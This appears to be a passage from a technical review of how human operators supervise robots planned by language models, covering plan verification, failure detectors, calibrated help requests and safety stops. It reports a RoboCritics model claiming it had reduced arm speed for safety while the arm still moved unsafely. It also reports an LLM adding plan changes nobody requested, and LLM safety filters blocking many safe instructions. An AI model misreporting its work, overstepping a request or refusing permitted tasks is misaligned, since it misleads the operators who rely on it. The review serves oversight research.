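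A stronger feeling of control helps a supervisor only if it comes with better decisions. Otherwise, it may make them more confident when they approve a faulty plan. Participants in the SHRIMP study were trying to get a robot to do what they wanted, which is different from deciding whether to reject a plan. The task in *PerceptTwin* (2026) was closer to that decision, because participants had to predict from a video whether a plan would succeed.

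Editing can also introduce new faults. In *A Human-in-the-loop Approach to Robot Action Replanning* (2025), people asked a language model in words to revise a robot's cleaning plan. They all got a workable plan in the end, after 2.4 rounds on average. But they rated 4 of their 24 requests as only partly satisfied, in some cases because the model had made changes that nobody had requested. An operator who asks for the lid to go on earlier may look only at the lid in the new plan and miss that the destination has changed. Highlighting every difference between the two versions would help. (Changes made while the robot is moving leave less time for such a comparison.)

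Approval also covers only the plan on the screen. Six of SHRIMP's users said that similar instructions produced different plans, and a change in the order of steps sometimes left an arm unable to reach its target. An operator who has approved a plan for "clear the bench" can't assume that the same instruction will produce the same plan next time.

Software could watch the preview instead of a person, but it is not yet very good at this. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo et al., 2026), a survey of model-written robot programs, reports that the best of 13 vision-language failure detectors reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77 at judging manipulation outcomes. Balanced accuracy averages the share of failures detected and the share of successes correctly passed, so guessing would score 0.5. A detector that caught 77% of failures and raised a false alarm on 23% of successes, for example,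 would score 0.77.

### Checking a plan against a written rule

Some faults are easier for software to find than for people, particularly steps in the wrong order. Temporal logic is a notation for rules about order and time, and software can test a plan against such a rule without running the robot. Its main operators are:

- G(p): p is true at every point in the plan
- F(p): p is true at some point in the plan
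- p U q: p stays true until q becomes true, and q must become true eventually

Suppose the operator wants the lid on the solvent can before the robot lifts it. Let "lifts" stand for the robot lifting the can, and "closed" for the lid being on. The rule is then:

(not lifts) U closed

In the correct workshop plan, the robot puts away the spanner and drill, presses the lid on in step 3 and picks up the can in step 5. The plan passes because the lid is on before the robot lifts the can. In the faulty plan, the robot carries the open can across the room and presses the lid on at the cabinet. When the software reaches the step "pick up the solvent can", "closed" is still false, so it reports a violation and names the step.

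The formula has two flaws. If the operator asks the robot only to put the drill away, the software rejects this harmless plan because it never involves the lid, so "closed" never becomes true. The software also accepts a plan that closes the can, reopens it and then carries it, because the rule stops applying once the lid has been on. A better rule is G(carries → closed), which requires the lid to be on whenever the robot is carrying the can. It rejects the faulty plan and the one that reopens the can, and it allows the robot to put the drill away.

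Lim, Tavakkoli Anbarani and colleagues applied this kind of check to plans in which GPT-5 assigned assembly work to several robots (*Logic-Based Verification of Task Allocation for LLM-Enabled Multi-Agent Manufacturing Systems*, 2026). One rule required one robot to move a pin before another moved a gear. Robots that work at the same time can finish their steps in many orders, so the software searched all the possible orders for one that broke a rule. If it found one, it sent GPT-5 the broken rule and the sequence of events that broke it, and asked for a repair, up to five times.

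When GPT-5 had the rules only in words, its plans satisfied 50% of them in the smallest scenario, 75.93% in the middle one and 50% in the largest. With the check and repairs, the figures rose to 92.5%, 91.67% and 86.25%. They fell short of 100% because GPT-5 did not always manage to repair the plan, not because the check missed violations. A complete search finds every violation of a rule in its model of the plan and raises no false alarms, as long as the rule and the model are correct. The software therefore still identifies an unrepaired plan as faulty and can keep it from running.

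The search slows as the number of robots grows, from an average of 0.1 seconds with two robots and three parts to 25.46 seconds with four robots and six parts. With one mobile arm, an operator would hardly notice the delay.

Getting the rules right is a greater difficulty. Lim and colleagues assume that an expert has validated every formula, but few workshops employ someone who can read temporal logic. In *U-Define*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to translate people's plain-English rules for everyday tasks, such as planning a holiday, into temporal logic. The text of 36 translated rules was on average 83.12% similar to versions the researchers wrote. Many differences were only in wording, but four translations omitted part of the logic. For example, a rule that the cook must get a snack while cooking became F(snack_given), which a snack at any time would satisfy.

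A similar omission could turn "the lid must be on whenever the robot carries the can" into F(closed), which requires only that the lid be on at some point. The faulty workshop plan satisfies this rule because the robot eventually presses the lid on. The operator would see a green tick next to a plan in which the robot carries open solvent past a grinder.

The software also has to translate the plan before checking it. U-Define's translations were 97.4% similar to the researchers' versions, but one turned a step for dicing tomatoes into a step for mixing. After an error like this, the software checks a different plan from the one on the screen.

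One safeguard is to translate each formula back into plain language and let the user confirm it. In *VeriPlan*, by Lee, Porfirio and colleagues (2025), the software checked plans only against the rules that users had ticked. Twelve people tried the system on everyday planning problems and rated its performance higher with this step than without it. Without it, five of them stopped within two attempts because they couldn't fix incorrect rules. The study measured opinions but did not count how many mistranslated rules people noticed. A language model also writes the plain-language version, which could look right even when the formula is wrong.

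VeriPlan's users could also set, as a percentage, how strictly the software applied each rule. At lower percentages, the software was less likely to include the rule in a check. People found the percentages hard to interpret, and U-Define replaced them with a choice between "hard" and "soft" rules. The lid rule would have to be hard, since at 50% VeriPlan might not check it.

Even a correct rule covers only what someone thought to include. To keep solvent away from sparks, an operator could add G(not (can_on_side_bench and grinder_running)). This works if the operator has thought of the grinder and the software receives a signal that it is running. Rules also refer to objects by name, so they depend on the system matching each name to the right object. If the system has matched "solvent" to the coolant bottle, the software will confirm that the lid is on "the solvent" while the actual solvent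 can is open on the bench.

### Asking a language model to find the mistakes

A language model can use general knowledge of how tasks usually go to find faults in a plan without a rule for each one. *VerifyLLM* (Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov, 2025) combines this approach with temporal logic. A model first turns the task description into a formula. It then checks each action in order, along with the neighbouring actions, and either keeps, moves or removes it, or adds a missing step before it. In one example plan for making tea, VerifyLLM removes a repeated pouring step and adds a missing step for putting in the tea bag.

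The check was much better at correcting the order of steps than at finding missing ones. It reduced order errors in plans for household tasks from an average of 16.48 per plan to 9.47, but missing actions barely changed, from 10.28 to 10.17. These counts are high partly because a very small language model wrote the plans, and partly because any departure from a single reference plan counted as an error, even if it was harmless. However, a missing step could well be one that the task requires.

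Temporal logic contributed little to VerifyLLM. When the researchers removed it, order errors rose only from 9.47 to 9.80. One possible reason is that the formulas may not specify the order of actions. In their tea example, F(heat_water) and F(add_tea) and F(serve) requires all three actions but allows any order, so a plan that serves the tea before heating the water would satisfy it. VerifyLLM uses the formula only as a hint to the language model, so it lacks the guarantee that a complete search provides.

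Grigorev and colleagues do not report separate detection and false alarm rates. Their best F1 score was 0.65. F1 combines recall, the share of real errors that the software flags, with precision, the share of flags that are correct:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Two systems that an operator would have to treat quite differently could both have an F1 score of 0.65. One could raise no false alarms but catch only 48% of errors. The other could catch every error, with about half of its flags being wrong.

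In *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents*, Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues (2025) had four language models look for unnecessary, contradictory and missing actions in 100 recorded household tasks. In one pass, the models found 68% to 80% of the errors (recall), and 85% to 100% of their flags were correct (precision). A simple rule-based program found 22% of the errors, and 71% of its flags were correct. With repeated rounds of criticism and revision, the pairing of models with the highest recall found 90% of the errors, but one in five of its flags was wrong.

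Precision differs from the false alarm rate, which is the share of sound actions that the software flags. Suppose a set of plans contains 100 faulty actions and 900 sound ones. A model with 80% recall and 93% precision flags 80 of the faulty actions and 6 of the sound ones, so its false alarm rate is 6 out of 900, or 0.7%. If the set had 100 sound actions instead, the same recall and precision would mean a false alarm rate of 6%.

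The test also differs from a workshop. People controlling a simulated robot produced the recorded actions, so the errors were human, and many were just wasteful, such as picking up a remote control while cooking. The models worked from the text alone, so they could not have detected a label on the wrong bottle. They also flagged some necessary actions, including picking up a plate for the second time while setting a table. A workshop robot that puts down the can to open the cabinet and then picks it up again could trigger the same false alarm.

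### Checking the movement

A plan can pass every check on its steps and still have the arm swing too fast. Kim, White and colleagues (2026), in *RoboCritics*, run the robot's program in simulation and record the position of each part of the arm over time. Five small programs, called critics, then examine this record:

- The collision critic measures the gap between the gripper and nearby objects.
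- The speed critic divides the distance each part has moved by the time it took. If part of the arm moves 6 cm in 0.05 seconds, its speed is 1.2 m per second, above the recommended limit of 1 m per second.
- The space critic issues a warning if the movement takes up more than half the permitted workspace.
- The pose critic looks for "spearing", a fast movement in the direction the gripper's fingers are pointing.
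- The pinch-point critic looks for parts of the arm that come close enough together to trap a hand.

Each critic returns "OK", "warning" or "error" with an explanation. The user can press a "Fix" button to have the language model rewrite the program.

Kim and colleagues also tried putting the same rules in the language model's prompt and asking it to check its own work. Over three tasks, programs written this way averaged 6.3 out of 10 for quality, against 7.7 with separate critics. The model would write that it had reduced the speed for safety, while the simulated arm still moved unsafely. An operator who read that explanation at an approval gate would have had no reason to doubt it. Neither method dealt with the pinch points reliably.

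In a study with 18 people, those who had the critics produced higher-scoring programs on the two easier tasks (6.78 against 5.56, and 6.67 against 5.44). On the hardest task the difference was not statistically significant. The same five critics supplied the quality scores, so the results show that people who receive warnings can get rid of them, which doesn't necessarily make the robot safer. The researchers did not compare the critics' verdicts with those of robotics experts and report no detection or false alarm rates.

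The critics check geometry and speed but have no information about what the objects are for. A slow, smooth movement would pass all five even if it put the coolant in the solvent cabinet or carried the open can. RoboCritics also used a fixed description of the scene, so it could not have accounted for a colleague who walked up to the bench after the simulation.

### Screening the instruction

Some systems start earlier and check whether the robot should attempt the task at all. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeGate, which uses a language model to list possible hazards in the instruction, the surroundings and the user's situation, and to note any missing information. SafeGate then applies fixed rules to reject instructions with a severe hazard that nothing can prevent, ask the user when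 critical information is missing, and authorise the rest.

If SafeGate authorises the instruction, it compiles a list of conditions for the plan. Some must hold throughout, some must hold before a particular action, and some must trigger a halt. Before the robot moves, the software checks these conditions by stepping through the plan, tracking what the robot is holding, which doors are open and how close people are. It checks the same conditions while the robot works. If one fails, the robot halts and the planner can't override the halt.

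Obi and colleagues compared SafeGate with two earlier rule-based systems, SELP and RoboGuard, and with two language models that judged the instructions directly. In the table, a request for clarification counts as a block.

| System | Unsafe instructions blocked (of 100) | Safe instructions blocked (of 83) | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 100 | 6 | 7.2% |
| SELP | 74 | 12 | 14.5% |
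| RoboGuard | 61 | 21 | 25.3% |
| GPT-4o alone | 100 | 40 | 48.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 100 | 73 | 88.0% |

These are the clearest detection and false alarm figures for any check described here, but they apply to instructions, not plans. That puts SELP at a disadvantage, because its designers assumed the instruction was safe and concentrated on planning. The SafeGate team also wrote the test themselves. Even if the test were representative, no misses in 100 cases would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 3%. The team tested the later checks, which cover the plan and its execution, on a real robot but reports no detection rates for them.

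SafeGate's most useful feature for an operator may be that it can request clarification, while SELP and RoboGuard can only accept or reject an instruction. Given "bring the bottle from the fridge to the person in the bedroom", SafeGate requested clarification because it had no information about the bottle's contents. SELP and RoboGuard would have accepted the instruction. A similar request would be useful in a workshop with two similar containers. But SafeGate requested clarification for only 28.3% of the instructions that the researchers considered ambiguous. GPT-4o did so for 91.3%, though it also questioned nearly half of the safe ones.

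Most instructions in a real workshop are safe, so even with a 7.2% false alarm rate, most of SafeGate's blocks could be false alarms. If 1 in 100 instructions is unsafe, SafeGate would block that one and about seven of the 99 safe ones, so roughly seven out of eight blocks would be false alarms. With GPT-4o alone, about 48 out of 49 would be. Operators who keep overriding false alarms may start overriding blocks without reading them.

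### Less work for the operator, or less scrutiny?

People can rely on an automatic check instead of checking a plan themselves. One RoboCritics user had not really analysed the warnings and assumed that "if it fixed the code, it'll work"; if it didn't, they would press the buttons again. Another left the critics until the task was nearly finished and treated them as fine-tuning. Others wanted more control because some fixes were too cautious. One person's robot got stuck avoiding an object it could have moved over.

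When VeriPlan's users worked with a plain language model and no automatic checks, eight of the 12 had trouble monitoring it for errors and checking its answers by hand. One said they might have accepted a wrong answer if they had been paying less attention. Checking every precondition in a long plan is tedious, and software does it more consistently.

Whether a check helps overall depends on how much it changes the operator's attention. Suppose 20 of every 100 plans are faulty and an operator working alone catches 70% of them. Six faulty plans get through. Now add software that removes half of the faulty plans first. Ten reach the operator. If the operator still catches 70%, three get through. If they relax and catch only 40%, six get through, and the software has gained nothing. In general, the combination is better when

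(1 − d) × (1 − c₂) < 1 − c₁

where d is the software's detection rate, c₁ is the operator's catch rate without the software, and c₂ is their catch rate for the faulty plans that remain.

The operator's catch rate is likely to be lower with automatic checks (c₂) than without them (c₁), even if the operator pays just as much attention. The software removes plans with errors that a careful reader could spot, such as picking something up with a full gripper or handling a lid too late. The remaining faults, such as a mislabelled bottle or a grinder that nobody mentioned, aren't visible in the plan. None of these studies measured both catch rates, so they can't show whether automatic checks make operators more effective.

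Running several checks also provides less protection than it appears to, because the simulation, the temporal rules and the language-model judge may all depend on the same object labels. If the detector has confused the two containers, the plan can pass all three checks, and the operator sees three green ticks. A more useful display would list what the software has checked and what it hasn't. For example, it could show that the lid is on before the robot lifts the can and that the gripper is free at the cabinet door, but that nobody has confirmed which bottle contains the solvent. The operator can then use the time at the gate to look at the bottles.

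## When the robot asks the operator for help

An operator who reads every plan and watches every movement has little time for anything else. Some systems therefore let the robot work alone and call the operator only when the software detects a failure or cannot settle on one action. How well this works depends on the rule for asking, because the operator saves no time if the robot asks too often and misses its mistakes if it asks too rarely.

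Language models are often confident when they are wrong. If a robot asks for help whenever the model's confidence falls below a fixed cut-off, such as 80%, the operator can't tell from that number how many errors to expect. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method called KnowNo, which uses a statistical technique called conformal prediction to set the cut-off from past cases with known answers. Several systems from 2025 and 2026 build on KnowNo.

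### Setting the cut-off

People first calibrate the system on N example cases:

1. For each case, the planner writes four possible next actions, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The options carry the letters A to E.
2. A person marks the correct option.
3. The language model has to pick a letter. The probability it gives each letter is that action's score. (Scoring whole sentences works badly, because longer sentences get lower probabilities whether or not they are correct.)
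4. The software computes an error score for the case, which is 1 minus the score of the correct action.
5. It sorts the N error scores from smallest to largest and takes the one at rank ⌈(N + 1)(1 − e)⌉, where e is the error rate the operator will tolerate and the brackets mean rounding up. This error score is the threshold q.

When the robot is working, it scores its options the same way and keeps every action that scores at least 1 − q. If exactly one action remains, the robot carries it out; otherwise, it asks the operator for help.

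Suppose the workshop robot has 400 calibration cases and the operator tolerates an error rate of 15%. Then (400 + 1) × 0.85 = 340.85, so q is the 341st smallest error score. If that score is 0.72, the robot keeps every action that scores at least 0.28. The operator says "put the solvent away", but the detector has labelled both the red can and the coolant bottle as "container". The planner gives 0.45 to picking up the can, 0.35 to picking up the bottle, and less than 0.28 to everything else. Both actions stay on the list, so the robot asks which container holds the solvent. If the scores had been 0.85 and 0.10, it would have picked up the can without asking.

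The rank formula works because, if the new case is drawn from the same mix as the calibration cases, its error score is equally likely to fall at any of the 401 possible ranks. The score therefore has a probability of at least 341/401, or just over 85%, of being no larger than q, in which case the correct action is on the list. This figure is an average over all possible calibration sets. An unlucky set could give a lower rate, so Ren and colleagues calibrate with a slightly stricter e, which makes the guarantee hold for 99% of possible sets.

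Because each step in a multi-step plan depends on the ones before it, Ren and colleagues give each calibration plan a single score, the lowest that the correct action received at any step. The robot uses the resulting threshold at every step, and the guarantee covers the whole plan.

### What the guarantee covers

In an office kitchen, Ren and colleagues gave a mobile arm instructions that were often ambiguous. For example, they told it to put "the bowl" in the microwave when one bowl was plastic and the other metal. With a tolerated error rate of 15%, the robot asked for help in 67% of cases, 87% of its plans were correct, and it completed 76% of the tasks. When it never asked for help, 62% of its plans were correct and it completed 51% of the tasks.

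In a second experiment, a robot arm sorted toy food over several steps with a tolerated error rate of 25%. It completed 74% of the tasks, compared with 38% when it never asked for help. It asked at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials. An operator would have had to stay nearby for nearly every task, although ordinary instructions would probably be less ambiguous than those in the experiment.

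A worse language model mainly takes up more of the operator's time. GPT-3.5 tended to favour options D and E over A and B, but 87% of its kitchen plans were correct because the robot asked the operator for help in 86% of cases.

The guarantee rests on four assumptions, any of which could fail in a workshop:

- New cases resemble the calibration cases. A delivery of unfamiliar containers could break this assumption overnight.
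- The person answers correctly. An operator who confuses the two containers will send the robot to the wrong one.
- The text that the planner receives describes the objects correctly.
- The robot can carry out the action it selects. The gap between 87% correct plans and 76% completed tasks in the kitchen came from actions that failed.

The tolerated error rate is also an average over all tasks. If one task in fifty involves solvent, the robot could get every one of those wrong and still meet an 85% target. Putting a spanner in the wrong tray counts the same as putting solvent next to the grinder. An operator who cares more about some errors than others would need to calibrate separately for the tasks where those errors can occur, with enough examples of each type of task.

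### Fewer questions, and different kinds of request

*CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) trains the language model to need fewer questions, whereas conformal prediction leaves the model unchanged. The training adds a penalty whenever the correct action and at least one other action both pass the cut-off. In a simulated grid world, a small planner choosing among six actions asked for help at 9.7% of steps, compared with 12.7% after ordinary training, with a tolerated error rate of 5%. Only 49.8% of missions finished without a question, because each mission has many steps where the planner might need to ask.

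Raising the tolerated error rate to 15% cut the robot's questions to 1.0% of steps, and 92.2% of missions finished without any questions. The share of correct plans fell only from 98.7% to 97.0%. The tolerated rate is an upper limit on errors, so an operator who sets it very low may get many more questions for a small gain in accuracy.

The trade-off was steeper for a robot following written directions through a building. Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra (2026), in *ENCP*, let the robot ask when its list of possible next moves was longer than a chosen limit. A shorter limit meant more questions:

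| Share of steps at which the robot asked | Routes completed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 71.2% |
| 6.4% | 76.9% |
| 32.3% | 91.1% |
| 68.7% | 98.8% |

These figures are optimistic, because the helper was a program that had the full map and never made a mistake.

The guarantee may not hold when new cases differ from the calibration cases. When Feliren and colleagues tested on routes from the same buildings, it held almost exactly. In new buildings, only one of six combinations of model and dataset kept the correct move on the list throughout a route as often as it should have. Wang and colleagues got better results with 80 missions in a different grid, where 98.1% of plans were correct against a target of 95%, but they changed only the layout and the objects, not the kinds of mission. A workshop that moves its robot to another room, or gives it other materials, should calibrate it again.

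Asking a question doesn't help when the instruction is clear but the robot can't carry it out. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) therefore give the robot three possible responses in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*. Their system generates ten candidate movements, predicts the outcome of each with a learned simulator, and describes the outcomes in words. A vision-language model then scores these outcomes against the instruction, along with the option "none of the above". If one outcome scores above a calibrated cut-off, the robot moves. If several do, it asks a question. If only "none of the above" does, it asks a person to take over the arm.

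On a real robot arm that put a cup into one of two bins, this raised the success rate for ambiguous instructions by 15% over a version without calibration. There were only 20 such trials, so the gain is about three more successes. The person intervened during 6% of the robot's working steps, compared with 10% when a person watched throughout and stepped in at will, and 16% when the robot requested help whenever several copies of its movement model disagreed. Yuan and colleagues counted each spoken question as a single step, however long the answer took, so the 6% understates the demand on the operator.

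### Whether a question is worth the interruption

A correct answer may still not justify stopping the operator's other work. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, work out the balance for a robot that has just failed and must choose a repair. They measure costs in retries. The right repair costs 1, the wrong one costs 11 (because the robot has to undo it and start again), and a question costs 3. The person's answer is right 80% of the time, useless 15% and wrong 5%. If p is the probability that the robot's own diagnosis is right, the expected costs are:

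cost of acting = 11 − 10p

cost of asking = 6 − 1.5p

Asking and acting have the same expected loss when p, the probability that the robot's diagnosis is right, is about 0.59. A robot whose diagnoses are right 40% of the time should ask, since the expected loss is 5.4 for asking and 7.0 for acting. At 80% it should act, with an expected loss of 3.0 instead of 4.8. If the loss from each question is higher, the robot should ask less often.

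Six open vision-language models did not behave this way after failures in simulation. Three of them, including Qwen2.5-VL, asked for help every time, whether the penalty for a question was 1 or 10. Llama 3.2 asked in only 19% to 29% of cases, even when the penalty was low. The models' stated confidence was not a useful guide either. On failed grasps, Qwen2.5-VL gave its confidence as 50 out of 100 every time. These are fairly small models and larger ones may do better, but the results support basing the rule for asking on the planner's measured accuracy instead of its stated confidence.

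A robot can avoid interrupting the operator with some questions by checking its own sensors first. Using force-sensor data, a simple classifier identified why an object had slipped from the gripper with 99% accuracy, but no classifier using camera data got above 55%. When Pathak and Krishna gave six models the force readings as ten lines of text, four diagnosed the cause more accurately than always guessing the most common one would.

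The wording of the operator's answer can also affect the robot's accuracy. In the main test, the answer repeated the wording of one of the robot's listed causes. When the answer instead described the same cause as a bystander might, such as the object "kept sliding right out of the fingers", Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy fell from 79% to 54%. Two of the four models tested this way handled such replies well. An interface that lets the operator tap one of the listed options would avoid the problem, provided the right option is on the list. It might be missing, because the two models examined most closely never asked an open question such as "what went wrong?" They mostly asked the operator to confirm or rule out a particular cause, usually one they already favoured.

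*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes into account whether the operator is likely to be able to help. Robots that explore tunnels or disaster sites often use a fixed rule, such as sending an alert after moving less than 4 cm in 12 seconds. The new system learns from 134 simulated runs to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and with help. Training rewards requests that lead to progress and penalises those where the robot would have managed anyway. In simulation and with real users, the robot explored more efficiently and sent fewer unnecessary alerts. Novices benefited most, and experts did no worse.

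Jiang and colleagues measure progress by the area the robot has explored. If a workshop robot were trained to ask for help in a similar way, with progress measured by finished tasks, the training would not encourage it to ask before putting the wrong bottle in the cabinet.

### Taking over the robot and updating the plan

Hasegawa and colleagues tested what happens after the request, in the rubbish-collecting experiment mentioned earlier. A Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm, had to pick up six pieces of rubbish. A Kachaka, a small wheeled robot with a box on top, carried them to a collection area. Help worked as follows:

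1. The Fetch fails to find, grasp or place an object, and the planner requests help.
2. The planner writes a request that describes the problem, for example that it could not find the object and needs the operator to pick it up. Planning then pauses.
3. The operator takes over by teleoperation, using a Quest 3 headset for the Fetch and a phone for the Kachaka.
4. The operator reports in words what they did, such as picking up a towel and placing it on the other robot.
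5. The planner updates the plan and continues with the next object.

Without the report in step 4, the planner might send the Fetch back to look for a towel that is already in the box.

Twelve people each spent 25 minutes in three conditions. The easy objects were a partly filled bottle and a snack cup. The hard ones were an empty bottle, which tipped over, and waste paper, which the detector often missed.

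| Condition | Objects collected (average, of 6) | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person controlled both robots throughout | 2.7 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Robots asked for help | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.66 |
| Robots worked alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robots collected nothing on their own because they got stuck searching for objects. They did clearly better with help from an operator. Full remote control did better still on average, but its advantage over help was not statistically significant, and an experiment with only 12 people could easily have missed a real difference. Even with full control, people collected fewer than half of the objects.

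The help condition did worst on the hard objects, partly because of the operators. Some typed instructions that didn't give the robot enough information, instead of taking control. Others made errors while placing objects in the box. One operator picked up crumpled paper that the software had missed and put it in the Kachaka's box, as requested. The repair had succeeded, but when the operator then tried to move the Fetch back to its starting posture, the two robots collided. In a workshop, a colleague standing near the arm would face the same risk while the operator was concentrating on the object.

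Everyone did the conditions in the same order, starting with full control. By the time the robots could ask for help, participants had spent 55 minutes practising and using the remote controls, which may have improved the results for that condition. The experiment also had no condition in which people took over without reporting back, so it can't show how much the report contributed. Overall workload did not differ significantly between the conditions, although some participants said the help system was less tiring than constant control.

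### When the robot is wrong and does not ask

Suppose the detector labels the coolant bottle "solvent" and fails to label the can. The planner's scene description then contains only one solvent, so picking it up scores 0.95 and every other action scores far lower. Only one action is above the cut-off, so the robot takes the coolant to the cabinet without asking. The planner made no mistake with the information it received, and its uncertainty is low because the error happened before planning began.

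Calibration that guarantees the robot is right in 85% of all cases still allows it to be right less often when it acts without asking. In Ren and colleagues' kitchen, 13% of plans were wrong and the robot acted without asking in 33% of cases. If all the wrong plans were among those cases, 39% of the unchecked plans would have been wrong, though the true share was probably lower.

Several experiments show robots acting when they should have stopped. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, an uncalibrated model sometimes picked a movement even when every candidate was faulty. *Proactive Robot Assistance via Event-Driven Reasoning over State Changes* (2026) describes a robot that infers what help someone needs from changes in the scene. When the scene provided too little evidence, its planner could still commit to an action instead of waiting. SafeGate did not ask about most ambiguous instructions. Hasegawa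 and colleagues did not study the effect of failures their robots missed, and told participants not to step in unless a robot asked.

A robot that has made an undetected error looks the same to the operator as one that is working well. A long period without requests for help may also make the operator less watchful.

One remedy is a failure detector that doesn't rely on the planner. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) trains a small network on the internal state of the model that moves the robot. When the network's failure score crosses a calibrated threshold, the robot pauses. The detector also predicts the type of failure, such as a missed grasp or a wrong target, and the system chooses a matching correction. In one demonstration without the detector, a robot told to put a mug on top of a shelf put it on the table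 instead. With the detector, it paused, adjusted its movement and succeeded. Such a detector could pause a robot that shows no uncertainty about its plan, but it also misses some failures.

A robot can also involve a person at fixed points, regardless of how confident it is. *Assistron* (2026) hands control of the gripper to the user whenever the robot moves from reaching towards an object to handling it. The user's involvement then doesn't depend on the robot detecting a problem, but it takes up their time on every grasp.

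A workshop could apply the same idea more narrowly and require the robot to ask before it moves any container of liquid. A rule that covered only solvent would fail if the detector mistook the solvent can for the coolant bottle, because the robot would then move the can without asking.

### How many robots one operator can cover

If each robot runs unattended for a time R and then needs the operator for a time I, one operator can cover roughly

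number of robots = R / I + 1

If each robot runs for time R between interventions and each intervention takes time I, the operator can help R / I other robots before the first needs help again. For example, if the robots run for nine minutes and each intervention takes one minute, the operator can cover ten robots.

The result equals 1 divided by the share of time that a robot needs a person. By that measure, one person could handle about 16 robots at Yuan and colleagues' 6%, and six at the 16% of the system based on disagreement. The calculation does not apply to the 10% for the condition in which a person watched throughout, because someone who has to watch one robot constantly cannot watch another.

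These numbers are upper limits. The intervention time has to include noticing the request, finding out what has happened, fixing the problem, reporting it to the planner and returning to other work. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robot safety methods, also warns that intervention rates are highly sensitive to calibration and the choice of threshold, so the share of time measured in one workshop may not apply in another.

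The formula also assumes that requests never overlap, but in practice some do. Suppose the ten robots still run for nine minutes and need help for one on average, but both times vary at random (following an exponential distribution, the usual assumption in queueing theory). The operator is then busy 83% of the time, and a robot waits an average of two minutes for one minute of help. At any moment, about two and a half robots are standing still. With five robots, the average wait drops to about half a minute, and the operator is busy a little under half the time.

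A single problem, such as a lighting failure or a batch of unfamiliar containers, may also cause every robot to ask for help within the same minute. The operator then has to choose which to help first, and the order of arrival is a poor guide. A robot that has dropped an open can of solvent needs help before one that can't find a spanner, even if it asked last. Each request therefore needs to include what the robot is holding and what has already happened, and the robot needs a safe way to wait.

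There is little evidence on how well people handle help requests from several robots. In *HMCF* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one supervisor shared a group chat with a team of at least three simulated robots, each with its own language model. Another model assigned the tasks, and if a robot's model disagreed with an assignment, the two models could ask the supervisor for a single "yes" or "no". The teams completed 92% of tasks with the supervisor and 88% without. Completion fell to 77% when the researchers also removed the robots' own checks of whether they could do a task, so those checks contributed more than the supervisor did.

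The experiment used an expert supervisor who always gave the right answer, and it counted steps rather than minutes, so it doesn't show how many robots one operator can supervise. Li and colleagues expect communication delays to become a problem with dozens of robots.

Their chat also lets the operator answer one robot privately, without sending the message to the other robots' models. If the operator privately tells one workshop robot that the red can contains the solvent, a second robot may soon ask the same question, or mistakenly pick up the coolant without asking.

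## Stopping the robot

A robot that doesn't detect its own error keeps working until a person or a safety device stops it. In the workshop, the operator could say "stop", press pause on a tablet or hit a red emergency button. A laser scanner on the robot's base could also stop it when someone comes too close. These stops differ in speed and in how much equipment must work for them to take effect.

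### From a spoken "stop" to the emergency button

A spoken "stop" depends on more equipment than any other method. The microphone has to pick it up over the grinder, speech recognition has to transcribe it, and software has to identify it as a command and pass it to the controller. If a language model in the cloud interprets the words, the network adds delay. If the interface gives no sign that recognition has failed, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the operator could lose a second or two waiting for the robot to stop when it never received the command. Speech is better suited to errors that aren't urgent, because the operator can stop the robot and explain the problem in one sentence ("stop, that's the coolant").

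A pause button doesn't rely on speech recognition, but its signal still passes through the robot's ordinary control software and often a wireless link. If either fails, the robot keeps moving. Engineers call a pause a normal stop. ISO 10218-1 (ISO, 2025), the main safety standard for industrial robots, covers normal stops separately from protective stops and emergency stops.

A protective stop is an automatic halt triggered by a safety function, such as the laser scanner. A person triggers an emergency stop with a dedicated device that overrides all other control. Both stops normally use safety-rated hardware independent of the planner. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard Siemens emergency stop. The button signals a fail-safe controller, which opens two heavy-duty switches to cut power to the motors. The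 second switch is a backup in case the first sticks.

The same engineers treat the protective stop as the main safeguard and the emergency stop as a supplement. An emergency stop works only if somebody notices the danger and can reach the button.

Stops also differ in what happens to the motors' power. The electrical standard IEC 60204-1 defines three stop categories:

| Category | Power to the motors | Wheeled arm carrying an open can | Walking humanoid |
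|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut immediately | Brakes lock the joints, and the jolt may spill the solvent | Falls |
| 1 | Stays on until the robot has stopped, then cut | Slows smoothly, then the brakes hold it | Stops walking, but falls when the power goes unless it is sitting or supported |
| 2 | Stays on after the robot has stopped | Slows smoothly, then the motors hold it | Stands and keeps its balance |

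A pause is usually a category 2 stop, which leaves the motors powered so the robot can continue straight away. An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, which cut power to the motors, because a robot with powered motors could start moving again if its software failed.

After a protective or emergency stop, the robot should not restart just because the person has stepped back or someone has released the button. In Ding and colleagues' test cell, the operator also has to confirm on a screen that work can resume. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) lists such a function, the restart interlock, among the additions to the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1. The interlock gives the operator a chance to check whether the can is still upright and decide whether the robot should continue with the old plan or a changed one.

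### Why the safety stop must bypass the language model

Engineers have to design a safety stop around its slowest possible response. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* explains that, to meet the functional safety standards, reaction times must include worst-case software execution times and allow for hardware faults. A language model's response time depends on the length of the prompt and the answer, and for a cloud model also on the network and the server load. If a stop relied on a planner that usually answered in half a second but occasionally took ten seconds, the safety calculation would have to use ten seconds, in which a person walking at 1.6 m per second covers 16 m.

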